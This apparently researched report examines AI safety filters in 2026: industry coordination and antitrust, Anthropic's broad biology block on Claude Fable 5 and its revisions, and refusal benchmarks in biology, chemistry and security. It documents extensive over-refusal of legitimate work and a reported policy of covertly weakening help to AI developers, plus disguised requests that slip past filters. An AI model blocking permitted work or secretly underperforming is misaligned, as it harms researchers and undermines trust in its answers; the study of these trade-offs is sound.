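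Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have a filter that misses one hazardous request in ten. If the filters make unrelated mistakes, an attacker who tries all three has about a 27 per cent chance of getting through at least one. If they make identical mistakes, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose that each filter also wrongly blocks one legitimate request in ten. All three would block only one legitimate request in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten if their mistakes were identical.

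Making the filters more alike hinders both attackers and legitimate researchers, since both rely on a second company making a different decision. Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes. Uniformity can also help attackers, because a jailbreak that defeats a shared filter works against every company that uses it, so members with similar safeguards have to repair them quickly. Exchanging jailbreaks helps them do this and hinders legitimate researchers very little.

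### Shared errors and content cartels

The argument that a business may refuse whom it likes weakens as an industry agreement becomes more effective, because a refused customer has fewer alternatives. If every leading developer refuses a biologist for the same reason, the industry has in effect made a rule about her research. The companies authorised one another to make that rule, without authorisation from her or her university.

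Social media companies faced this objection first. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for identifying terrorist content, which they later ran through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. When one company removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that identifies it like a fingerprint. The other companies compare new uploads with the hashes and decide under their own policies whether to remove a match.

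The database is useful because people who want to spread a video of an attack will post it on every platform they can. But the same footage might be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, and its hash is identical. If the first company made a mistake, the others may repeat it. The person who posted the video may never learn that the decision to remove it began at another company. The public cannot tell from a list of hashes what the videos contain.

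The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) called arrangements of this kind content cartels. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, she warned that companies acting together without accountability could set the limits of online discussion in a way "just as problematic as an unaccountable monopoly". When companies set the rules together, a user who dislikes them gains nothing by moving to another platform, so competition does not protect speech in the way people usually hope.

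Her warning applies better to the Forum's work on dual-use prompts than to its exchange of jailbreaks. A hash identifies one file, whereas a dataset of model questions and answers can teach a filter to recognise a whole type of request, including requests that nobody at the Forum has considered. An error in such a dataset could spread further than an error in the terrorism database. The Forum also has nothing like the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions.

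Defenders of cooperation have a reasonable reply, and part of it comes from Douek, who also asked what is good about collaboration and what could redeem it. A Jotwell review of her essay treats the choice between centralised and distributed moderation as a difficult trade-off. Six companies working separately would not necessarily be more accountable than six working together, and might just make six sets of private decisions, some with less expertise. The Forum at least publishes much of its reasoning about thresholds, so a biologist who disagrees can challenge it, and it has asked the public to comment on its jailbreak scale.

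The subject is also narrower than terrorism. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, but hardly anyone defends helping a stranger make smallpox. This part of the reply is convincing for the most dangerous requests but much less so for ordinary virology, where scientists disagree about what is too risky to explain. Companies could freely share information about attackers and jailbreaks while each decides doubtful cases for itself. That would keep most of the protection and let a wrongly refused researcher try another company.

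### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may agree on, even for the sake of safety. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026), a preliminary analysis by an American antitrust scholar, explains that courts usually accept genuine safety standards. They apply the "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to prove that the group behind a standard has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In the leading case, a court upheld a private organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators against a manufacturer whose design the organisation had rejected.

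The companies lose this protection if they use safety as a pretext. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote in a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code, regardless of whether plastic was safe. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors gave an engineering society false information to make it disapprove a rival's valve. Hovenkamp thinks courts are unlikely to accept a bare agreement between AI companies to hold back innovation, because profit-seeking competitors can't be trusted to choose the right amount.

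By this reasoning, a common test for hazardous biology answers would probably be lawful if the companies based it on evidence and applied it evenly. A joint list of customers whom no member will serve would be legally riskier, since it starts to look like a boycott. The law offers little help to a researcher who gets the same refusal from several companies. The cases above all concerned products that someone had kept off the market. She would normally have to show that the companies had agreed to turn her away, and similar refusals from similar filters do not amount to an agreement.

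The companies say the uncertainty itself discourages useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress for clearer rules on sharing security information. A company can ask the US competition authorities for an opinion in advance, but this often takes months, according to Just Security.

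In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect companies that cooperate against AI security risks, including biological and chemical ones. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office says companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and prove in court that they qualified for the exemption. That would involve a public authority, but according to PolicyRisk (2026), the government would withhold the information companies submit from public disclosure, so researchers affected by a joint rule might still not hear about it.

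The bill has become entangled in a dispute over a broader exemption, which AI companies have requested so that they can slow down development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An agreement to slow down would reduce competition much more than exchanging jailbreaks would, but suspicion of such an agreement could easily delay permission to exchange jailbreaks.

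Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, are planning a stronger body. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its standards. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

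## The biology block on Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 without waiting for an industry standard. Under its own rule for biology, it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Two months later it narrowed the rule after users complained, but professional biologists gained little.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with very dangerous research, and its models had improved at real scientific tasks.

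Its example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are harmless and carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict whether altered versions of the virus's shell would assemble properly. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, made these predictions better by reasoning alone than a specialised protein model did. This skill helps in designing gene therapies and might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

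However, this test doesn't fully explain the new block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, shows that every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards had also beaten the specialised model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent, far above the human experts' average of 22 per cent, but Opus 4.8 also beat the experts, with 47 per cent, and Anthropic sold that model without blocking most of biology.

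A planning exercise gives the block stronger support. Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the expert pairs, which suggests that the model made up for much of the knowledge the generalists lacked. Independent graders thought the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six pairs is a small sample, though, and the time saved is an estimate. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

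Anthropic compares such results with two thresholds. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It meets the second if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as meeting the first threshold and judged that it fell short of the second, though it found that judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on whether a model meets either threshold.

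Anthropic adopted the broad block to reduce the risk of new weapons, even though it had assessed that the model had not reached the relevant threshold. That may well be sensible when the measurements are so uncertain, but a biologist who had read the thresholds beforehand would have had trouble predicting the rule.

The filter offers less protection against states, which are among the attackers Anthropic worries about. The company thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model, in which case no filter would help. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritising this at the time.

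Anthropic also accepted an overly broad filter to avoid a later release. Goldman (2026) noted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The earlier release gave customers in other fields access sooner and let Anthropic start charging them, but biologists bore much of the burden of the broad filter.

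Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users and all the new filters, including those against hacking and attempts to copy the model, so it does not show how often the biology filter triggered in biology sessions. If 2 per cent of sessions were about biology, every one of them could fall back to the weaker model while the average stayed below 5 per cent.

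### How the classifier decides

Anthropic keeps the classifier's rules in a document it calls a constitution, which is separate from the better-known constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The rules set out which biology requests the classifier should block and which it should allow. Anthropic uses them to develop training data, and the classifier learns from that data to sort requests it has not seen before. If the rules are vague about a harmless activity, or the data contain few examples of it, the classifier may block requests about it even though nobody intended that.

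Anthropic places biology requests on a line that runs from clearly benign, through a safety margin of probably harmless requests and then dual-use requests, to clearly harmful. Blocking begins at a point on this line called the decision boundary. At launch, Anthropic set the boundary so close to the benign end that the filter stopped many requests that were almost certainly harmless.

A developer can reduce false positives by setting the classifier to block fewer requests, but some hazardous requests it misjudges will then get through too. Training the classifier to tell harmless requests from hazardous ones more accurately avoids much of this trade-off, but no classifier does this perfectly. Someone might reword a question about making a virus more transmissible until it looks like coursework, and a safety margin that also blocks some harmless requests gives the filter a better chance of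 catching it.

### The August revision

Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. On 7 August it announced that, in its own tests, the new version had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent.

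Anthropic had asked for comments on the new rules from what it described as a diverse range of experts inside and outside the company. It did not name them in the announcement or say what they had advised, so a virologist reading it could not tell whether Anthropic had consulted anyone in her field or taken their advice into account.

By then the blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, and some users had reported sessions stopping mid-task. The revision was meant to help biology students, doctors, nurses, and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

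The virologist's question about how influenza enters a cell is now an awkward case, because it is both textbook material, which Anthropic wanted to allow, and virology, which Anthropic wanted to keep blocking.

The 85 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing which requests Anthropic tested. In August the company described it as a drop in biology-related fallbacks generally, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a drop in blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description could be accurate even if almost nothing had changed for professionals.

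Anthropic also measures errors against its own rules. It intends the filter to block even a toxicologist's legitimate question, so it doesn't count that block as a false positive, though the toxicologist probably would. Independent researchers have measured refusals in other ways, but Anthropic judged its revision by its own count.

### When almost every alarm is false

Even a fairly accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 1,000,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful. A filter with a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags about 50,000 of the legitimate requests. If it catches nine of the ten harmful ones, it flags more than 5,000 legitimate requests for each harmful request it stops. Cutting false positives by 85 per cent leaves about 7,500, still more than 800 for each harmful request stopped.

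The 5 per cent here is a share of legitimate biology requests, whereas Anthropic's figure was a share of all sessions. Anthropic's launch filter blocked almost all biology, so its false-positive rate on legitimate biology requests must have been much higher than 5 per cent. If a filter flagged all million requests, cutting the flags by 85 per cent would still leave 150,000 requests flagged.

Anthropic may still judge the stricter filter worthwhile because missing a dangerous request could do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. Suppose that each false positive costs the user one dollar in lost time or a slightly worse answer. The stricter filter then costs users about $50,000 per million requests. If an engineered epidemic would do a trillion dollars of damage, the filter is worth having if it lowers the chance of one by more than 1 in 20 million. With only 7,500 false positives, a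 reduction of about 1 in 130 million would be enough.

But this reasoning can justify almost any block. Even a filter that flagged all million requests would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the epidemic by more than 1 in a million. The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of one dollar. If false positives delayed research into treatments, their average cost might be closer to a thousand dollars. The stricter filter would then have to lower the risk by more than 1 in 20,000 to be worthwhile, which is a much stronger claim about how much difference one model makes. Opus also usually still answers flagged requests, so the filter removes only the extra help that Fable would have given.

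If the revised filter catches the same nine harmful requests, the launch filter's other 42,500 false positives brought little benefit except some protection against disguised requests. But Anthropic did not have the better filter in June. It had to choose between a crude filter and a later release, and the crude filter is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

### From Opus 5 to Fable 5.2

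Anthropic also made fallbacks less disruptive by using a better model to answer blocked requests. At launch, biology requests went to Opus 4.8. In July, with the release described in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company began sending them to Opus 5, which scored about 10 percentage points higher on an organic chemistry test and about 8 points higher on a protein test. Opus 5 was still weak at long research tasks it had to carry out on its own, so a scientist who wanted a week of analysis would probably notice the switch, while one with a single question might barely notice it.

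Fable 5.1 followed in September. In chemical and biological tests, Anthropic found the underlying model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier, and kept the same restrictions on biology research. It did loosen its cybersecurity restrictions, letting users ask Fable to find weaknesses in software but not to write code that exploits them. However, it also chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become better at hacking. Margins may grow as models improve, even if the filters also become more accurate.

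In its 9 November release, Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the public model and referred biomedical organisations that needed more access to its recently expanded verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, although the company now has a newer Opus 5.5. This is possibly because Opus 5.5 is too capable for the purpose. Without safeguards, it scored 82.6 per cent on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic keeps Opus 5 as the fallback while Fable improves, blocked biologists will fall further behind Fable's other users with each release.

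### Limits that users could not see

Biology fallbacks come with a notice in Anthropic's apps, but at launch one other restriction did not. Fable was to give deliberately weaker help to people developing frontier AI models, for example with the systems used to train those models, without their knowledge. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. Anthropic planned to weaken the help by altering users' prompts, steering the model's internal workings or making small adjustments to its parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

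The rule was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, so it was not about weapons. It is still relevant to whether users can see the rules that bind them, because someone who got a poor answer might have blamed the model or her own question and would have had no reason to appeal.

Within hours of the release, AI researchers protested against the passage, buried in a 319-page document. Goldman reported that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the company "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

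Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now fall back to Opus with a notice, as biology questions do. Willison thought the company should have dropped the restriction entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. It argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some are competitive, but that it made a serious mistake in how it first imposed the restriction.

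Anthropic had a practical reason for the secrecy, and it could also apply to biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and make very few mistakes. Much of the burden of openness therefore falls on legitimate users with borderline requests. When Anthropic reversed the policy, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives.

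That drawback seems acceptable. A biologist who knows that a filter has affected her answer can reword her question, complain or go to another company. If the answer is weakened without her knowledge, she may waste months of laboratory work on it.

Even a visible fallback can be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

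The public learned about the hidden limits only because Anthropic disclosed them. The company deserves some credit for that, but the episode also shows how much users depend on developers to disclose such limits. If another developer secretly weakened its model's answers, users would find it very hard to prove.

### What complaints could change

Anthropic responded to complaints about Fable by loosening its biology filter in 59 days, even though a US export-control order had led it to suspend the model during that time. NIH took thirty months to revise its recombinant DNA guidelines. A public agency that had to hold hearings would have struggled to act as quickly as Anthropic did.

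But users could only complain. Anthropic alone chose the experts, decided which requests to count and set the date of the change. If it had decided that the false positives were acceptable, no outside body would have reviewed the decision. It can still tighten the filter again at any time on the same authority. The complaints helped Anthropic see what problems its rule was causing people, but they did not give it a mandate.

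Complaints also work better for some people than for others. The hidden limits affected about three requests in ten thousand, but many of the people who objected had large audiences, and Anthropic gave way in about a day. Students and patients with everyday biology questions waited two months, and virologists and toxicologists without special access were still waiting in November. Part of the difference is technical, since adding a notice is much easier than retraining a filter. Research virology is also more dangerous than interpreting a blood test. Still, a company that responds to complaints will tend to fix what annoys most of its customers first, which leaves small groups such as virologists waiting longer.

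Nearly all of this pressure was on Anthropic to loosen the filter. The people who would suffer if the filter let too much through are mostly not Anthropic's customers, and they have no blocked requests to complain about.

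## What refusals cost biologists, chemists and security researchers

A complaint shows that a filter blocked one person's request, but not how often filters block legitimate research or what scientists lose as a result. Several groups tried to measure refusals in 2026, and two of the main biology tests seem at first to contradict each other.

### Research that sounds dangerous

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave AI agents 107 biology tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published papers. The other 46 were fictional and concealed a hazard, which an agent could find only by working through the attached data. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. In one of the fictional tasks, a user asks for help producing a protein and attaches its sequence without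 naming it. The agent has to examine the sequence to discover that the protein is a toxin.

The group tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with software that lets it open files and run tools, and ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both.

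Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the model began reasoning about the task. OpenAI's filter stopped 40 per cent of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4 per cent.

Across the 16 configurations, the two refusal rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface text of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a company with a stricter filter would probably refuse more of both kinds of task, however the filter worked. The gap between the two rates is more persuasive. A filter that recognised hazards should refuse hazardous tasks more often than routine ones. But the routine tasks were full of phrases like "immune evasion", and the experts had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. A filter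 that reacted to wording would therefore refuse the routine tasks more often, as most of the configurations did.

Because the experts picked routine tasks that often sound alarming, the percentages are a poor guide to everyday science. OpenAI's filter probably blocks much less than 40 per cent of biology as a whole. The group argues only that a developer who refuses these tasks is being stricter than the journals that published the methods, not that an ideal model would accept every one. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* adds that the test could not separate classifiers from the companies' other safeguards, since an outsider can see that a request was blocked but not which safeguard blocked it.

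The group also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok, a model from xAI, correctly rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the concealed hazards, up from 13 per cent. This suggests that a model that examines the data first can detect hazards a filter misses. But the gain is small, and the filters blocked so many runs that few were left to analyse.

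### Plain questions, sorted by risk

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio took a simpler approach. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 single questions to 52 models, with no files and no follow-up. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions, and the group sorted them into three tiers:

- 249 concern catastrophic harm, such as how to obtain live, highly dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
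- 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 concern benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives each model a hazard score for refusing questions in the first two tiers and a separate score for answering the benign questions in the third, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Hazard scores ran from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the benign questions, and the clearest exceptions were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best hazard score but answered only 76.3 per cent of the benign questions, and most of those it wrongly refused were close to the boundary with dangerous subjects. The paper concluded that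 over-refusal was, for now, a minority problem.

By the autumn, at least one leading model was refusing far more. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests from October onwards. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, answered 37.3 per cent of the 144 benign questions on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November. Both scores are well below the lowest in the original study. The model's hazard score stayed near 99 per cent throughout.

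Anthropic unblocked about 28 harmless questions within a week while still blocking almost as many hazardous ones. The earlier blocks therefore seem to have added little protection against people who ask plainly. They may have added more against people who disguise their requests, which is the purpose of Anthropic's safety margin, but BioTIER doesn't test such requests.

Grok 4.7 also changed in the same weeks. Its hazard score fell from 88.5 to about 80 per cent, while it answered slightly more benign questions. Earlier in the year, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on hazardous questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, and it still answered nearly all the benign ones. A developer can evidently tighten its filters considerably without harming ordinary users.

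GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98 per cent of BioTIER's benign questions, yet OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks in the other test. Both tests can be right, because a model can answer a plain question about a toxin but not help a scientist who uploads the toxin's structure and asks for something that binds to it.

The two groups also count the same refusal differently. Suppose a virologist without special access asks how to engineer a virus for a legitimate experiment. Under BioTIER the model should refuse, and doing so raises its score, whereas Wintermute's group would probably count the refusal as a hindrance to research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer reports its own model's BioTIER results, describes the benchmark as measuring refusals under a specified policy for general users. A high score therefore means that a model's refusals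 match SecureBio's judgment of what to withhold from those users. Neither test measures how useful the withheld answer would have been.

### When one refusal stops a project

Scientists increasingly use AI agents to run a series of steps, and a refusal at any step can end it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in protein design in *RefusalBench*, for which they wrote 47 sets of three matched prompts. Within each set the task stays the same, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms.

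Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 per cent or less of the prompts about human proteins. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 91.5 per cent. Opus 4.5, an earlier version, refused only 32.9 per cent. It already refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals could not have blocked any more of those. Anthropic's models refused about 10 per cent of requests to predict a human protein's structure but 84 per cent of requests to design a human enzyme. The prompts were generated from templates and databases, and real scientists might phrase their requests in ways that trigger fewer refusals.

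If a filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, each independently, a project with five tasks would avoid a block only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If the filter blocked 10 per cent of tasks, the figure would be 59 per cent.

Blocks within a project are likely to be correlated, because its tasks tend to mention the same organism, use the same files and pass through the same filter. If the first task gets through, the second probably will too. If the filter treated every task in a project alike, 60 per cent of projects would finish and the rest would stop at the first step. The actual share that finish is probably between 8 and 60 per cent. The losses would also be concentrated in certain laboratories. A group studying toxins might be blocked every day, while a group studying photosynthesis might never be. A person who is blocked can reword the request or accept an answer from the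 fallback model, but an agent working overnight may stop.

### Chemistry

There is less evidence for chemistry. The most detailed comes from a company building an automated chemistry laboratory. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models how to make 282 compounds. Fifty were benign, and the rest were poisons, explosives, chemical weapons, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models at their highest reasoning setting, excluding replies that began to help and then broke off.

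| Model | Benign compounds refused | Other compounds refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 39% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 looks like the best compromise here, but it did worse on a second set of 201 designer drugs, most of them close chemical relatives of controlled substances. Its refusals seem to have depended more on how well known a compound was than on how dangerous it was. Fable did better on the unfamiliar compounds, refusing about 85 per cent of them. This is an argument for a strict model, since someone trying to avoid a filter would probably choose an unlisted compound.

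Some of Fable's other refusals are much harder to defend. Wang and colleagues also asked 800 basic questions, such as what a molecule weighs or how many rings it has. Fable refused 38 of them at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, mostly when the molecule was a biologic, a drug made from biological material. The web page *fable5 classifier fpr* describes a small test in June 2026 in which Fable blocked more than half of the college chemistry questions, all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance, but chance clearly doesn't explain why Fable blocked every school biology question. Anthropic's August revision of the filter was meant to fix this kind of error.

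These tests count refusals but don't follow any chemist's work, so they can't show whether anyone lost an experiment because of a refusal. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemistry.

### Defensive security

People who defend computer systems have to study attacks, so their questions often resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them overall. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware and 43.8 per cent of requests for help in hardening a system (closing off its weak points).

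The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other prompts. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts in which students explained that they were authorised to do the work, compared with 11.6 per cent of prompts without such an explanation. When the researchers removed the explanations from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised.

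The researchers also tried to predict which prompts would be refused. They did little better than chance using only the presence of suspicious words and claims of authorisation, but much better using a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, so replacing one alarming word may not prevent a refusal. However, the three models date from 2024, and these percentages don't describe current ones.

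Much of the evidence on Fable 5 comes from individual reports. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said at the model's launch that it rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Yet in the small test from June, Fable blocked none of the 15 computer security questions. These were academic, so the filter may have been more tolerant of textbook knowledge than of practical work, whereas a biology student would have found the reverse.

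Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, welcomed Fable's return after the US export-control order but wrote that its safeguards now "trip over defensive work". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order. Their complaint was mainly about the government, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* also describes their fear that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders already relied on.

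Anthropic has since relaxed some of these blocks. According to *how good is fable 5 for cybersecurity*, a blog post by the security vendor MindFort, Opus 5 lets all users search source code for weaknesses but still blocks penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers should weigh a request's use in an attack against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests, based on the technical content and not on what users say about their intentions. That seems sensible after the students' experience, although a developer would still have to decide how much defensive value justifies a given risk.

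### Delay, weaker answers, unreproducible work and abandoned topics

The most visible harm from refusals is delay. A student with a homework question may lose a minute rewording it, but delay is more serious for someone under attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a security incident in 2026, commercial models blocked its analysis of the attackers' real commands and code because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigation from misuse. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, told LatchBio that his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 was "one of frustration". It is hard to estimate lost hours from that remark, and Boyle has a stake in the subject, but frequent small interruptions can add up.

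When a fallback model answers a refused question, the user loses less time but gets a weaker answer. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found before launch that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. The effect depends on the task. On the 800 basic chemistry questions, Fable averaged 87.5 per cent at its highest setting when refusals counted as wrong answers, and 96.4 per cent when Opus 5 answered the refused questions. On the long research tasks where Opus 5 is weak, the user probably loses more and may not be able to tell what a better answer would have contained.

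Refusals can also make research impossible to reproduce. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an authorised security project in which a model refused work it had done the week before, after the provider changed its classifier. The researchers had not changed their code. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission that its improved filter came "at the cost of flagging benign requests more often". It recommends that researchers build their systems so that another company's model can take over, which means extra work for them.

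Special access can also make results hard to check. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and used OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification programmes to switch off the usual safeguards. GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. With the default filters on, OpenAI blocked every attempt, so a scientist outside the programme could not check the result. Biologists who describe a method that depends on a particular model face a similar risk, since the SecureBio figures show that a model's refusals can change greatly within a week.

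Abandoned topics are the hardest effect of refusals to detect. A researcher who expects to be refused may stop asking, or choose a project that the filter doesn't block. A doctoral student choosing between two viruses, for example, might reasonably prefer the one she can use AI to study. She sends no request about the other, so the developer has no record of her decision, and a falling number of blocks could even mean that people like her have given up. None of these studies followed scientists over time, so they don't show whether this is common.

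### Weighing the losses against a catastrophe

Developers reply that one engineered epidemic could do more harm than all these losses together. In the earlier calculation for Fable 5, whether that risk justified the filter depended heavily on how much harm each false positive did. The benchmarks provide a good deal of information about how often false positives happen, but almost none about how much harm they do.

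Some of the losses, such as a student's wasted afternoon, are different in kind from the catastrophe that the filters are meant to prevent. But the blocked work also includes antivenom design, vaccine research and malware analysis. If filters slow down the people who would detect or stop an attack, they add to the danger they are meant to reduce. Developers can answer that their verification programmes are for these users, but this only helps those who can get in.

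How much danger the filters remove is just as uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, gave a substantive answer to 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous questions, so a strict filter at Anthropic doesn't stop a person who is willing to switch models. The filter may still matter if the weaker model's answers are wrong or incomplete, but Marshall and colleagues did not grade their quality. They also summarise a randomised trial in which beginners attempted virology-related laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025. The AI group did not do significantly better overall, though it showed signs of doing better on individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models have improved considerably since.

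To compare the two sides properly, a developer or regulator would need to know:

- what share of blocked requests are legitimate in each field, judged by independent specialists reading a random sample;
- what those users did next, including the hours they lost and the experiments they changed or dropped;
- how much worse the fallback's answer was than the one the filter withheld;
- how many people with harmful aims the filter stopped who could not have found equally good help elsewhere;
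- how much that help would have raised their chance of success, based on laboratory trials with current models.

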